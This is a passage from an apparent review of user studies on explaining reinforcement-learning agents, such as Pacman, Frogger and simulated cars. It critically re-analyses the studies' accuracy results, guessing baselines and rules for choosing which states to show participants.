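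The last two columns count participants out of 100. The bottom row gives the results expected from guessing.

| Explanation | Correct answers | At least one of four right | Three or four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips of similar training situations | 53.0% | 91 | 44 |
| Forecasts of future reward | 34.9% | 87 | 9 |
| Descriptions of the next action | 28.7% | 72 | 8 |
| Saliency maps | 22.5% | 67 | 5 |
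| Guessing | 25% | 68 | 5 |

Only the clips let a large share of participants get most of their answers right. The results for saliency maps and next-action descriptions look much like those of 100 people guessing. Across all 16 questions, the best participant got nine right and the worst got one.

The clips may have worked simply because they showed the agent playing. Towers and colleagues had no control condition, so no participants watched ordinary footage of the same agents. If randomly chosen clips also led to about 53% accuracy, finding a training situation that resembles the current one would add nothing to accuracy.

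Participants who saw the clips still mixed up some goals. When the agent's goal was Eat Dots, 46 of the 100 answers were Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts, and only 41 were correct. An agent that clears dots also runs over energy pills, so in a few seconds of play it can look as if it is after pills and ghosts. Accuracy was highest for Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts, at 69%, but this was partly because participants chose it so often. It received at least 143 of the 400 answers, and people who chose it that often without looking at the clips would have identified this goal correctly about 36% of the time.

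The main thing this task adds to ranking is that a list of goals also shows which agents participants confused with one another. A correctness rate for ranked priorities shows only how many mistakes they made about each car.

### Right answers for shallow reasons

Participants had the second-highest accuracy when shown forecasts of future reward, but most of their advantage over guessing came from Lose a Life, the only goal they could recognise from a minus sign. They identified it 50.5% of the time and the other three goals about 30% of the time on average.

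A simple model shows how much of the result the minus sign could explain. Suppose a share $x$ of participants noticed the sign and understood nothing else, while everyone else guessed among all four goals. For Lose a Life, the share of correct answers would be

$$x + \frac{1-x}{4} = 0.505$$

which gives $x \approx 0.34$. For the other goals, participants who noticed that the rewards were positive could rule out Lose a Life and guess among three options. Their group's accuracy would be

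$$\frac{0.34}{3} + \frac{0.66}{4} \approx 0.28$$

Averaged over the four goals, this comes to 33.5%. Observed accuracy was 34.9%, and with 400 answers a gap of 1.4 points could easily be due to chance. There is therefore no good evidence that participants learned anything from the forecasts beyond the sign. If everyone had noticed the sign and guessed the rest, accuracy would have been 50%, nearly as high as with the clips.

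With next-action descriptions, participants also did much better on one goal, identifying Survive 46.5% of the time but averaging only 23% on the other three. Their tendency to answer Survive would have produced about 36% accuracy on that goal by itself, so the descriptions added perhaps 10 percentage points.

Towers and colleagues suggest that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than trying to die. The counts only partly fit this idea. If participants had no preference, each goal would have received about 100 answers. Eat Dots received 111 and Lose a Life 86, and both differences are small enough to be chance. Participants chose Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts far less often than either, although it is a sensible way to play. This may be because a single move rarely suggests a two-stage plan, in which Pacman eats a pill and then chases a ghost.

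The answers about the clips are better evidence of this reluctance. When the agent was trying to die, 45 answers out of 100 were right, 28 named Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts, and 21 named Survive. Almost half the answers gave a sensible goal to an agent that was trying to die. An agent that runs at ghosts to die looks like one that runs at them to eat them, which may explain many of the 28 but is a less convincing explanation for the 21. Seeing a sensible goal where there is none is a serious mistake for someone checking an agent for faults, because a faulty agent would pass as a competent one.

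With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues conclude that the maps misled participants, because people and networks rely on different features. This may be true, but guessing would often produce the same pattern. If participants guessed, each of the four options would be equally likely to be the most common answer, so the chance of a wrong one being most common for every goal is $(3/4)^4$, or about 32%. The clearest case was Lose a Life, which participants mistook for Eat Dots in 37 answers out of 100. That is well above the 25 expected from guessing, but it was the most striking of 16 such counts.

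### Naming the object that matters most

In the GANterfactual-RL experiment, Huber and colleagues recruited 90 experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid tasks, and divided them into three groups. Everyone saw still frames of five important moments from each of three Pacman agents' games, each labelled with the agent's action. The control group saw only these frames, while the other two groups could also move a slider under each frame to turn it gradually into an altered frame meant to make the agent act differently. One group's altered frames came from GANterfactual-RL, and the other's from the older method that had helped people find the flawed Space Invaders agent.

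| Group | Participants after exclusions | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 30 | 0.8 |
| Older method | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

Even a favourable guessing strategy earns about 0.6 points under this marking rule, so the control group did slightly better than guessing. Participants with GANterfactual-RL frames did better than the control group in 74% of pairs (U = 181, p = 0.001) and better than the group with the older method in 64% (U = 232, p = 0.038).

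Huber and colleagues also conclude that the older method helped, but the evidence is weaker. They had predicted that its frames would mislead people, and tested only whether the control group scored higher. That one-sided test gave p = 0.953, so a test in the opposite direction would give about 0.047, which is barely significant. They would also have chosen that direction after seeing the result.

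The exclusions could have favoured GANterfactual-RL. Huber and colleagues removed people who never looked at an altered frame, a rule that could not apply to the control group. They also removed people for reasons such as nonsensical answers and unusually fast completion. They excluded seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the group with the older method and none from the control group. If all nine had scored zero, the averages would be 1.27, 1.10 and 0.8 respectively. GANterfactual-RL would still have a large lead over the control group, but would lose most of its lead over the older method.

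The frames were surprisingly helpful, given that many of them were wrong. When Huber and colleagues fed altered frames back to the three agents, GANterfactual-RL frames produced the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time, compared with 20% to 28% for the older method. Participants may have learned more from seeing which objects changed than from the predicted action. A frame in which the ghosts have moved draws attention to ghosts, even if the real agent would not have changed its action. Researchers could test this by showing another group frames with random objects altered. If that group did no better than the control group, the particular changes must matter.

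Huber and colleagues describe their participants' score as 10 points lower than the roughly 60% that participants scored with reward decomposition in Septon and colleagues' study. But their participants scored 1.65 out of 3 with GANterfactual-RL, which is 55%, so the gap is about 5 points. Guessing also earns only 10% to 20% of the points in their task, compared with about a third in Septon and colleagues' task. After correcting for guessing as in the COViz results, the scores are 40% for reward decomposition and between 44% and 50% for GANterfactual-RL. The agents and answer keys also differed between the studies, so neither the raw nor the corrected scores show which explanation is better.

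### Choosing which agent should play

Altered frames did not help the same participants choose which of two Pacman agents should play for them. One-sided tests of whether GANterfactual-RL helped gave p = 0.852 against the control group and p = 0.876 against the older method. Values this far above 0.5 mean the GANterfactual-RL group tended to do slightly worse than the others, though not significantly.

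Huber and colleagues attribute this result to participants' limited knowledge of the game. Researchers could test this explanation by telling participants how many points each style of play usually earns, then checking whether GANterfactual-RL improves their choices. The study could also have missed a small benefit, because Huber and colleagues planned for groups of 28 to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

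*Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with a different result. In it, 133 people on Mechanical Turk did both kinds of task. One of the three Pacman agents had the game's standard rewards, another earned points only for power pills, and the third had the standard rewards plus a penalty of 100 for being eaten by a ghost. Participants watched five clips of each agent, chosen by frequency sampling or by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids near-duplicate scenes. Half the participants also saw a green saliency map laid over the clips.

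To test whether participants understood the agents' strategies, the researchers asked them to choose up to three objects that mattered most to each agent. Participants then saw the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them. A choice was correct if that agent had the higher average game score. Participants made three of these comparisons, so guessing would get 1.5 right on average.

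| Display | Strategy score, three agents together | Correct choices out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency sampling | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| Frequency sampling with saliency maps | 0.73 | 1.95 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| HIGHLIGHTS with saliency maps | 2.55 | 2.13 |

Without saliency maps, HIGHLIGHTS improved both the strategy score (p = 0.008) and the choice of agent (p = 0.014). With saliency maps, it improved the strategy score (p = 0.00003) but did not significantly improve the choice of agent (p = 0.18). So a display can help with both tasks, unlike the altered frames.

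The likely reason is that HIGHLIGHTS changed which moments viewers saw. Its clips show agents in high-stakes situations, so viewers can judge skill without first working out what the agent wants. In the GANterfactual-RL experiment, all groups saw the same moments. The altered frames added clues about the agents' reasons but no new evidence of their skill.

The results with saliency maps show even more clearly that the two tasks measure different things. When the researchers added maps to frequency-sampled clips, participants scored higher on choosing agents (1.95, up from 1.63) but showed no sign of understanding the agents' strategies better, as the strategy score fell from 1.5 to 0.73. Neither change is firmly established. The researchers tested only for improvement, with p = 0.062 for choice and p = 0.965 for strategy. The strategy result implies a p-value of about 0.035 for a test of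 whether the maps lowered the strategy score.

Participants could get a high strategy score without noticing any difference between the agents. They earned a point for choosing an object connected to the agent's goal and a point for choosing Pacman, and lost half a point or a whole point for other objects. Someone who chose only Pacman every time would have earned 3 points, more than any group's average. Participants in the HIGHLIGHTS groups also named each agent's specific goal more often, which is better evidence that the clips helped people tell the agents apart.

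The same problem affects the one sign that saliency maps helped people understand the agents' strategies. Participants described each agent in their own words, and an independent coder sorted the descriptions into categories for scoring. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, those with saliency maps scored 2.13 and those without scored 1.5 (p = 0.088). Most of the difference came from remarks that the agent attended to the area around Pacman. These remarks raised scores but didn't distinguish the agents, because all three attended to that area.

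### Telling a better agent from a worse one

Participants in the Pacman experiments saw a separate display for each agent and had to compare the agents from memory or by switching between displays. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) showed both agents on the screen at once. Its method, DISAGREEMENTS, finds states where the agents choose different actions and shows what each agent does next. Amitai and Amir compared it with HIGHLIGHTS in two experiments.

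In the first, 74 people watched agents play Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping between logs. These agents all had the same rewards and differed in skill:

| Agent | Training runs | Difference | Average game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2,000 | none | 110,000 |
| Limited vision | 2,000 | notices approaching cars less well | 55,000 |
| Mid-range | 1,000 | half the training | 50,000 |

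Participants said which agent was better in each of the three pairs. Those who saw DISAGREEMENTS clips chose correctly significantly more often on every pair. The p-values were about 0.00002 for each of the two pairs that included the expert, and 0.018 for the pair of limited-vision and mid-range agents.

The HIGHLIGHTS group did poorly, partly because one clip showed the expert jumping back and forth between logs, which some participants took for indecision. Unlike the DISAGREEMENTS group, the HIGHLIGHTS group could not see what the other frog would have done in the same place.

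The DISAGREEMENTS group also saw more of each agent, which may explain some of the improvement. For every pair, they watched two videos of five clips, with both agents in each clip, so they saw each agent in about ten clips. The HIGHLIGHTS group watched one video of five clips per agent. Giving them ten clips per agent would test whether the extra footage made a difference.

The correct answer is also less certain when comparing the limited-vision and mid-range agents. The limited-vision agent's average score is only 5,000 points higher, and each average comes from ten games. Amitai and Amir do not report how much scores varied between games, so another ten games might have put the mid-range agent ahead. The expert is clearly the strongest, with about twice the score of the others.

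This experiment shows that people can recognise the more skilful of two agents when they see the agents act differently in the same situation. It doesn't show whether people can recognise differences in preferences, because all three frogs had the same goal.

### Saying how two cars' preferences differ

The second experiment asked directly how two agents differ in their preferences. Amitai and Amir trained three Highway cars with different rewards. All of them earned points for avoiding collisions, and each had further aims:

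- **ClearLane** earned points for driving fast and for keeping its distance from the car in front.
- **SocialDistance** earned points for keeping its distance from the nearest few cars.
- **FastRight** earned points for driving fast and for being in the right-most lane.

The 45 participants saw both DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS, in random order. With each method, they compared FastRight with SocialDistance and ClearLane with FastRight, and answered two questions per pair about which car showed a trait more strongly. The reward functions determined the correct answers. Amitai and Amir left out the comparison of ClearLane with SocialDistance because both cars earned points for keeping their distance.

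Participants could not score well here by treating the two cars as the same, because each time they had to say which car had more of something.

The results were mixed. For FastRight and SocialDistance, participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir explain that this was mostly because participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS did badly on one question. By coincidence, all the HIGHLIGHTS clips of SocialDistance showed the car in the right-most lane, so the car seemed to value that lane.

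For ClearLane and FastRight, participants did worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.187). The DISAGREEMENTS clips for this pair were misleading because some showed ClearLane in an empty lane, where it could drive faster than FastRight and seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance.

Both outcomes therefore depended on what happened to appear in a few clips. A p-value of 0.014 means that the difference would probably reappear if new participants watched the same clips, but it doesn't show whether the difference would reappear with new clips of the same cars. To test this, researchers would have to make several summaries of each pair and show them to different participants, as Septon and colleagues did with their frequency-sampled summaries.

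Amitai and Amir conclude that DISAGREEMENTS is at least as useful as HIGHLIGHTS for conveying differences in behaviour. But a non-significant result could also come from a real disadvantage that 45 people were too few to detect. To support their conclusion, Amitai and Amir would need to set the smallest disadvantage that would matter and show that the data rule it out.

Some answers marked wrong accurately described the clips. A participant who said that SocialDistance preferred the right-most lane had seen it drive only in that lane. The clips were unrepresentative if the car normally used all four lanes, but if it spent most of its time on the right, perhaps to keep away from traffic, the answer key was wrong. Measuring each car's time in each lane, speed, and distance from other cars would show which explanation is correct.

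### Finding when an agent's behaviour changes

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, asked people to work out when an agent switches between two behaviors. The agent was a faulty Highway car built from two separately trained policies. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car directly below it on the screen, when a policy that tried to hit other cars took over. Participants first saw two clips of the fault and suggested what triggered it, then used a tool to check their ideas.

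Eight of the 13 participants, all graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning, used ASQ-IT, which let them request clips that met certain conditions, such as starting in the second lane. The other five could only browse clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. Answers earned 0 to 3 points, with 3 for naming the exact trigger.

| Tool | First suggestion | Final answer | Exact trigger in final answer |
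|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 of 5 |

The students who could request clips improved, while those who could only browse got worse. One student who could only browse complained that watching the same behaviour repeatedly didn't help, because they needed evidence that could disprove an idea. Three of the five identified the right trigger at some point but abandoned it for a vaguer one.

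The scoring exaggerates the decline, however. A first suggestion earned 2 points if it included the exact trigger among several possibilities, but the final answer had to be a single idea, so it could not earn 2. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users started with 2 points, so their scores could only rise to 3 or fall to 1 or below. One rose and two fell. With so few people, the difference between the tools could also be due to chance.

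## How the choice of states changes the result

Researchers in these studies choose which states the explanation shows and, if they ask for predictions, which states participants make predictions about. Either choice can raise or lower scores even if the explanation method and the participants stay the same.

### Rules for choosing what to show

Researchers record hundreds or thousands of runs of each agent but show participants only a handful of moments. Frequency sampling picks those moments at random. The alternative is to score every recorded state and show the highest-scoring ones. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir (2018) introduced, scores a state by how much a bad action there would lower the agent's expected return.

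Septon and colleagues used two versions of that score. On Highway, they took the gap between the best and the worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In Pacman, they took the gap between the best and the second-best action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \underset{a}{\text{second-highest}}\; Q(s,a)$$

The formula for Pacman is different because the game has four diagonal moves that it converts into ordinary ones. The agents often ignored these duplicates and gave them low Q-values, so the worst action was of little interest. However, the new formula has a weakness when a diagonal move has the same effect as the best move. The two moves then have the same true Q-value, so the gap between them should be zero, and the formula gives a high score only if the network underestimates the duplicate.

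The two formulas can rank the same states differently. The Q-values here are invented:

| Situation on Highway | Left | Right | Faster | Slower | Continue | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car just ahead, both side lanes free | 60 | 59 | 5 | 58 | 10 | 55 | 1 |
| Gap in the right lane about to close | 48 | 60 | 45 | 47 | 46 | 15 | 12 |
| Open road | 58 | 59 | 60 | 58 | 59 | 2 | 1 |

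Best minus worst ranks the slow car first, because the agent would lose nearly all its future reward in a crash. Any other agent would too, so a clip of the car avoiding a crash reveals little about this agent's priorities. Best minus second best ranks the closing gap first, and the agent's move to the right there suggests that it values the right lane.

The choice of formula may partly explain why HIGHLIGHTS raised scores in Pacman but not on Highway. Only the Pacman version also filtered out near-duplicate states. Running both versions in both environments would show whether the environment or the selection rule was responsible.

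Researchers first tested Q-value gaps as a way to show skill. Amir and Amir found that people judged agents' capabilities better with HIGHLIGHTS than with baseline summaries, and better still when the states were also chosen for variety. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that states with the largest gaps tend to show an agent at its best, and that earlier user studies mainly examined how proficient people thought the agents were.

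A state that shows an agent's skill well may reveal little about its priorities. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* applied the best-minus-worst formula to its food-eating Pacman agent, and the highest-scoring states had Pacman right next to food. The gap between the best and worst actions is large there because Pacman either eats the food or walks away from it, but most people could predict without an explanation that it would eat the food.

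### Why large Q-value gaps made poor COViz clips

When Amitai and colleagues chose states for COViz by the Q-value gap, the two paths in the clips were almost identical. Splitting the gap into two parts shows why. Let $p$ be the chosen path and $q$ the alternative, each $k$ steps long, and let $V(s)$ be the highest Q-value in state $s$. On average,

$$Q(s,a^p) - Q(s,a^q) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t\,(r^p_t - r^q_t) \;+\; \gamma^k\left[V(s^p_{+k}) - V(s^q_{+k})\right]$$

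The sum is the reward the agent loses during the clip by taking the alternative. The term in square brackets is how much worse the agent's prospects are when the clip ends. If the car can undo the forced move immediately, that term is close to zero, and a large gap means only that the agent lost a lot of reward during the detour. Losing that much reward also gives the agent a strong reason to end the detour quickly.

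For their main studies, Amitai and colleagues therefore scored states by the last states of the two paths:

$$Im(s) = \left|V(s^p_{+k}) - V(s^q_{+k})\right|$$

The Good Citizen has weights of 8 on the right lane and 3 on lane changes. Ignoring speed, traffic and discounting, two steps in the right lane earn 8 + 8 = 16, while moving left and immediately back earns 3 + (3 + 8) = 14. The Q-value gap is 2, but both paths end in the same place. The second row of the table shows an invented overtaking decision, in which the chosen action loses 4 points during the clip but leaves the car 5 points better off at the end.

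| Decision | Reward gained during the clip | Value gained at the end | Q-value gap | Last-state score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the right lane, or leave and return | +2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Overtake, or drop back | −4 | +5 | 1 | 5 |

The Q-value gap ranks the pointless clip first, and the last-state score ranks the useful one first. Amitai and colleagues note that the difference between the rules depends on the environment, because in some tasks an agent cannot return to its original path after one wrong move. The last-state score also misses some useful clips because it compares values rather than positions. A clip in which the two cars finish in different lanes with equally good prospects scores zero.

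If the researchers had kept using the Q-value gap to choose states, participants would have watched a green car and a red rectangle drive almost on top of each other. COViz would probably have scored no better than ordinary clips, and readers might have concluded that seeing alternative outcomes doesn't help people. A disappointing result therefore reflects both the explanation and the states used to test it, and the same explanation might do well with other states.

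### COViz with randomly sampled states

When Amitai and colleagues repeated their main study with frequency-sampled states, the display combining COViz and reward decomposition had an advantage only on the less informative states. On those states, participants who saw only COViz or only reward decomposition did worse than chance. On informative states, both explanations helped, as did the combined display.

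Combining the two explanations may thus protect people against a poor choice of states. This would be useful because a passenger or developer cannot always arrange to see an agent in revealing situations. However, a single explanation was enough when the states were good, so the claim that two explanations are better than one should be limited to cases where the states are poor.

This evidence is weaker than that from the main studies. The researchers do not report scores for the repeat in the paper's main text, or explain there how they decided which states were informative. If they based this on participants' performance, it would be unsurprising that every explanation worked on the informative states. A coin toss is also the wrong baseline if participants had three options.

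The result also matters for explaining why the combination works. If the less informative states were ones where the two paths hardly separated, the clip would add almost nothing to the bars. The combined display's advantage over reward decomposition would then have to come from something else, most likely the extra set of bars for the alternative action. Comparing the scores for each state with how far the two paths separated would test this.

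### States where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent separately, which causes problems when people have to compare two. Amitai and Amir explain that two good agents may treat the same states as important and act the same way in them, so their summaries look alike even if the agents differ elsewhere.

Their DISAGREEMENTS algorithm looks for the differences directly:

1. One agent, the Leader, starts a run. In each state, the program also looks up the action that the other agent, the Disagreer, would take.
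2. If the actions match, the Leader carries on.
3. If they differ, the program saves the state and lets the Disagreer act alone for 5 steps in Frogger or 10 on Highway.
4. The program returns to the saved state, and the Leader continues with its own action until the next disagreement.
5. After 10 runs, the program pairs each of the Disagreer's paths with the Leader's path from the same state and scores the pair.
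6. It keeps the five pairs with the highest scores, leaving out pairs that overlap too much with others.
7. It repeats the whole process with the roles swapped, because the Leader's choices determine which states come up.

To score a pair, the program first puts both agents' Q-values on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

An agent's value for a state is its highest $Q'$ in that state. The program adds the two agents' values to get $V(s) = V^L(s) + V^D(s)$, and the score is the difference in $V$ between the last states of the two paths. Amitai and Amir compare last states because agents can disagree strongly about something trivial. For example, two agents driving cars may each give the other's choice a low value, overtake on different sides, and be back in the same position a few steps later.

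Adding the values has an unfortunate effect for studies of preference. As Amitai and Amir describe it, the score is high when both agents agree that one path ended well and the other badly. Agents with different priorities will often disagree about that. The ratings in this table are invented:

| Cause of the disagreement | Leader's last state, rated by Leader and Disagreer | Disagreer's last state, rated by Leader and Disagreer | Score |
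|---|---|---|---|
| Different preferences | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 1.3 − 1.3 = 0 |
| Different skill | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 |

In the first row, each agent ends up where it wants to be and would dislike the other's position. This is a clear difference in preference, yet it scores zero. The bias towards differences in skill may be one reason DISAGREEMENTS helped people pick the better Frogger agent but gave mixed results on the preferences of Highway cars. Calculating the gap between the two last states separately for each agent, then adding the gaps, would avoid the problem. Both rows would score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

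### A filter for differences in preference

The filter that Gajcin and colleagues designed does the opposite and tries to discard differences in skill. It starts from the same kind of disagreement, with each agent acting alone for up to 10 steps. Let $o_A$ and $o_B$ be the states that agents $A$ and $B$ reach. The three conditions, on the agents' confidence, the starting state $s$ and the outcome, are:

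$$\frac{\max \text{softmax}(Q_A(s)) + \max \text{softmax}(Q_B(s))}{2} > 0.8$$

$$|V_A(s) - V_B(s)| < 0.1, \qquad |V_A(o_A) - V_B(o_B)| < 0.1$$

Softmax converts an agent's Q-values into positive shares that add up to 1, and a share close to 1 for the best action means the agent strongly prefers it. The values in the other two conditions are also on a scale from 0 to 1. In the invented example, the filter would keep the difference in preference, because each agent rates its own last state 0.9, but reject the difference in skill, because the ratings are 0.9 and 0.4.

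The confidence condition is less strict than it looks because it applies to the two agents' average share, so one agent can have a share of 1 and the other only a little over 0.6. It also depends on the scale of the rewards. If an agent's two best actions have Q-values of 10 and 9 and the rest are far lower, the best action's share is 0.73. If every reward is ten times as large, the values become 100 and 90 and the share is above 0.999, although the agent's ideal behaviour is unchanged. Converting the Q-values to a scale from 0 to 1 would not help, because with five actions the largest possible share would be about 0.40 and no disagreement would meet the condition.

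In the lane-merging experiment, the filter kept few disagreements even between agents with different strategies. The table compares the cautious baseline car with cars that had different weights on progress:

| Weight on progress | Strategy | Disagreements with the baseline | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | merges behind, like the baseline | 1,490 | 0 |
| 2 | merges in front | 2,779 | 182 (7%) |
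| 3 | merges in front | 2,464 | 216 (9%) |
| 4 | merges in front | 2,756 | 927 (34%) |

Many of the rejected disagreements were probably trivial, since pairs of cars trained on the same reward disagreed about as often. The experiment shows that the filter avoids false alarms, but Gajcin and colleagues had no separate count of the real differences in preference, so they couldn't measure how many the filter misses.

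The filter was tested only on trained agents, not on people. It outputs a one-sentence description of whether one policy prefers states with smaller or larger values of features such as $x$, $y$ and $v$. A layperson would find this description hard to interpret. Showing participants clips of the disagreements that pass the filter would be a more promising test.

### Predicting an agent in new situations

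The states participants have to predict matter as much as the ones they see. In the ranking studies, participants did not have to predict new states and could go back to the explained states while answering. This kept memory from affecting the scores, but the results don't show whether people could use what they had learned on a stretch of road they had not seen.

Huang and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that shared a three-lane road with one other car. The simulated car had to merge, pass a slower car or deal with a tailgater, and each situation allowed two strategies, such as merging in front or behind. Participants watched examples of the car's driving. Then, in each of six new situations, they picked which of four paths best matched the car's style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the rating was scored as positive if they were right and negative if they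 were wrong.

The researchers chose the examples with a program that modelled how a viewer would infer the car's reward weights. For a viewer who reasons perfectly, one example was enough to rule out every other set of weights the program considered. Real participants did significantly better (p = 0.025) with examples chosen for a viewer who cannot tell similar paths apart. So whether a state is informative depends on the viewer as well as the agent, and none of the Q-value formulas accounts for the viewer.

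The number of examples people saw was almost unrelated to their performance (r = 0.03), but the variety of examples was related to it. People who had seen the car use only one of the two strategies in a situation tended to assume that it always used that one. They did worse on the other strategy than people who had seen neither. Huang and colleagues counted examples of the tested strategy as helpful and, if there were none, examples of the other strategy as harmful. This count correlated strongly with the scores (r = 0.83), although they devised it after noticing the pattern.

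A follow-up experiment gave weaker support. Examples chosen for an imperfect viewer and covering every strategy did significantly better than examples from random situations (p = 0.049), but random examples covering every strategy did not (p = 0.159). The paper reports p = 0.07 for the overall effect of covering every strategy, but its test statistic, F(1, 107) = 1.82, corresponds to p ≈ 0.18.

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested people on an agent in conditions for which it had not trained. The agent had learned to reach a goal in a four-room grid from one starting room, and it usually failed when it started in another. Participants watched 10 paths and then chose which of three videos showed what the agent did from the new room. The paths came from one of three sources:

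| Paths shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random paths from the training room | 4% |
| Paths through states where the agent was most certain of its action | 15% |
| Paths from many places across the grid | 36% |
| Guessing | 33% |

A score of 4% is far worse than guessing. One of the wrong videos always showed the agent succeeding, and Frost and colleagues observed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Choosing the most decisive moments barely helped, because none of the recorded paths entered the new room. HIGHLIGHTS and frequency sampling have the same limit, since they can pick only from states the agent reached during recording.

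The paths from across the grid corrected the false impression, but participants learned little else from them. With only 10 participants per group, 36% is indistinguishable from guessing. In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given state. The three groups scored 63%, 64% and 69%, which did not differ significantly. Each agent in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%. All three groups scored below that, though above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

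### Some scenes are much harder than others

A study that tests prediction in only a few scenes may get a different result with other scenes. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), Iyer, Li and colleagues asked 40 people to predict a Pacman agent's next move in 10 scenes. After watching a short clip, half of them saw three ordinary screenshots and half saw object saliency maps, which shade each object by how much removing it would change the agent's Q-value.

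Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups, at 58.0% with the maps and 56.5% with screenshots. But accuracy varied greatly between scenes (p < 0.001), and so did the effect of the maps (p = 0.005). People with screenshots did better on scene 2, while people with maps did better on scenes 3 and 9. In scene 9, Pacman could turn left towards a cherry or keep going down towards some pellets. 75% of the people with screenshots predicted that it would go for the cherry, while 60% of those with maps correctly predicted that it would continue down.

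Saliency maps would have appeared helpful in a study that used only scenes like 3 and 9, but harmful in one that used only scenes like 2. None of the three differences would be significant after a strict correction for testing 10 scenes (p = 0.027, 0.007 and 0.025), so the maps' effect in any one scene is uncertain, but there is stronger evidence that their effect varied across scenes.

Accuracy varied much less between people than between scenes. If everyone had a 57% chance of answering each of 10 questions correctly, luck alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 13 and 10 points. Recruiting more participants would therefore have made the results for these 10 scenes more precise, but would not have shown what would happen in other scenes. That would require more scenes and an analysis that treats both scenes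 and participants as samples.

Work on image recognition shows that the mix of test items can affect how accurately people predict a program's output. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, had 64 people predict whether a program would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. In pilot studies, the program's output was easy to predict for photographs with high recognition scores and almost unpredictable for those close to its cut-off, so the researchers chose photographs with scores in between. Saliency maps raised accuracy from 55.1% to 60.7% (p = 0.045).

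Participants were right 79.4% of the time when the program correctly recognised the animal, 46.9% when it reported one that was not there, and 36.7% when it missed one. The program correctly recognised the animal in only 6 of the 14 photographs, and participants' average accuracy was about 58%. If correct recognitions had made up 90% of the test and the two kinds of error 5% each, the same participants would have averaged about 76% without understanding the program any better.

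*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to estimate how hard a robot's behaviour will be to predict in a new environment. Researchers could use this estimate to give every group an equally difficult test, or to check whether an explanation helps only in easy environments.

### Testing where two agents differ

If two agents usually act alike, a test on ordinary states can hide the fact that someone sees no difference between them. Suppose that two cars, A and B, choose between two actions and differ in 10% of states. The table gives the scores of three people who all predict Car A perfectly:

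| What the person believes about Car B | Car B, all states | Car B, disagreement states only |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 100% | 100% |
| It always does the same as Car A | 90% | 0% |
| It always does the opposite of Car A | 10% | 100% |

Here, the person who scores 90% has learned nothing about how the cars differ. On a short test, they could get full marks, because 20 states chosen at random have a 12% chance of including no disagreement states ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$).

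Testing only on disagreement states exposes the mistake, but it gives full marks to a passenger who believes that the cars never agree, even though that passenger would be wrong about Car B's driving 90% of the time. It could also lead participants to overestimate how different the cars usually are.

Researchers can avoid both problems by testing both kinds of state and reporting the scores separately. If $d$ is the share of states in which the agents differ, accuracy in ordinary use is

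$$(1-d) \times \text{accuracy where they agree} + d \times \text{accuracy where they differ}$$

For example, if the cars agree in 90% of states, someone who predicts correctly in 95% of those states and 40% of the rest would be right 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5% of the time. Scoring the two kinds of state separately lets a test include as many disagreement states as it needs without distorting the overall figure.

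The share $d$ also depends on which agent is driving, because a car that keeps to the right meets different traffic from one that weaves. Researchers should measure it with each agent in control, as DISAGREEMENTS does by swapping the Leader and the Disagreer. They should also check that the disagreements reflect preferences, since cars trained on the same reward can also disagree often. Failing to predict those disagreements would not mean that a participant had misunderstood either car's priorities.

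## Study length, mental effort and presentation

More scenes and questions would make most of these results more reliable, but they would also make the studies longer, and tired participants skim and guess. In pilot studies for COViz, Amitai and colleagues found that showing more clips per agent lengthened the study and raised participants' *cognitive load*, the mental effort a task takes, so they settled on four clips. Towers and colleagues asked 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation, and participants took a median time of 14 minutes and 8 seconds. In a future study they would ask more, either five or six questions about each of the four kinds or ten to twelve about each of three, so that a single mistake matters less.

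### What extra questions add

If a person has a probability $p$ of answering each question correctly and answers $m$ questions, luck gives their score a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

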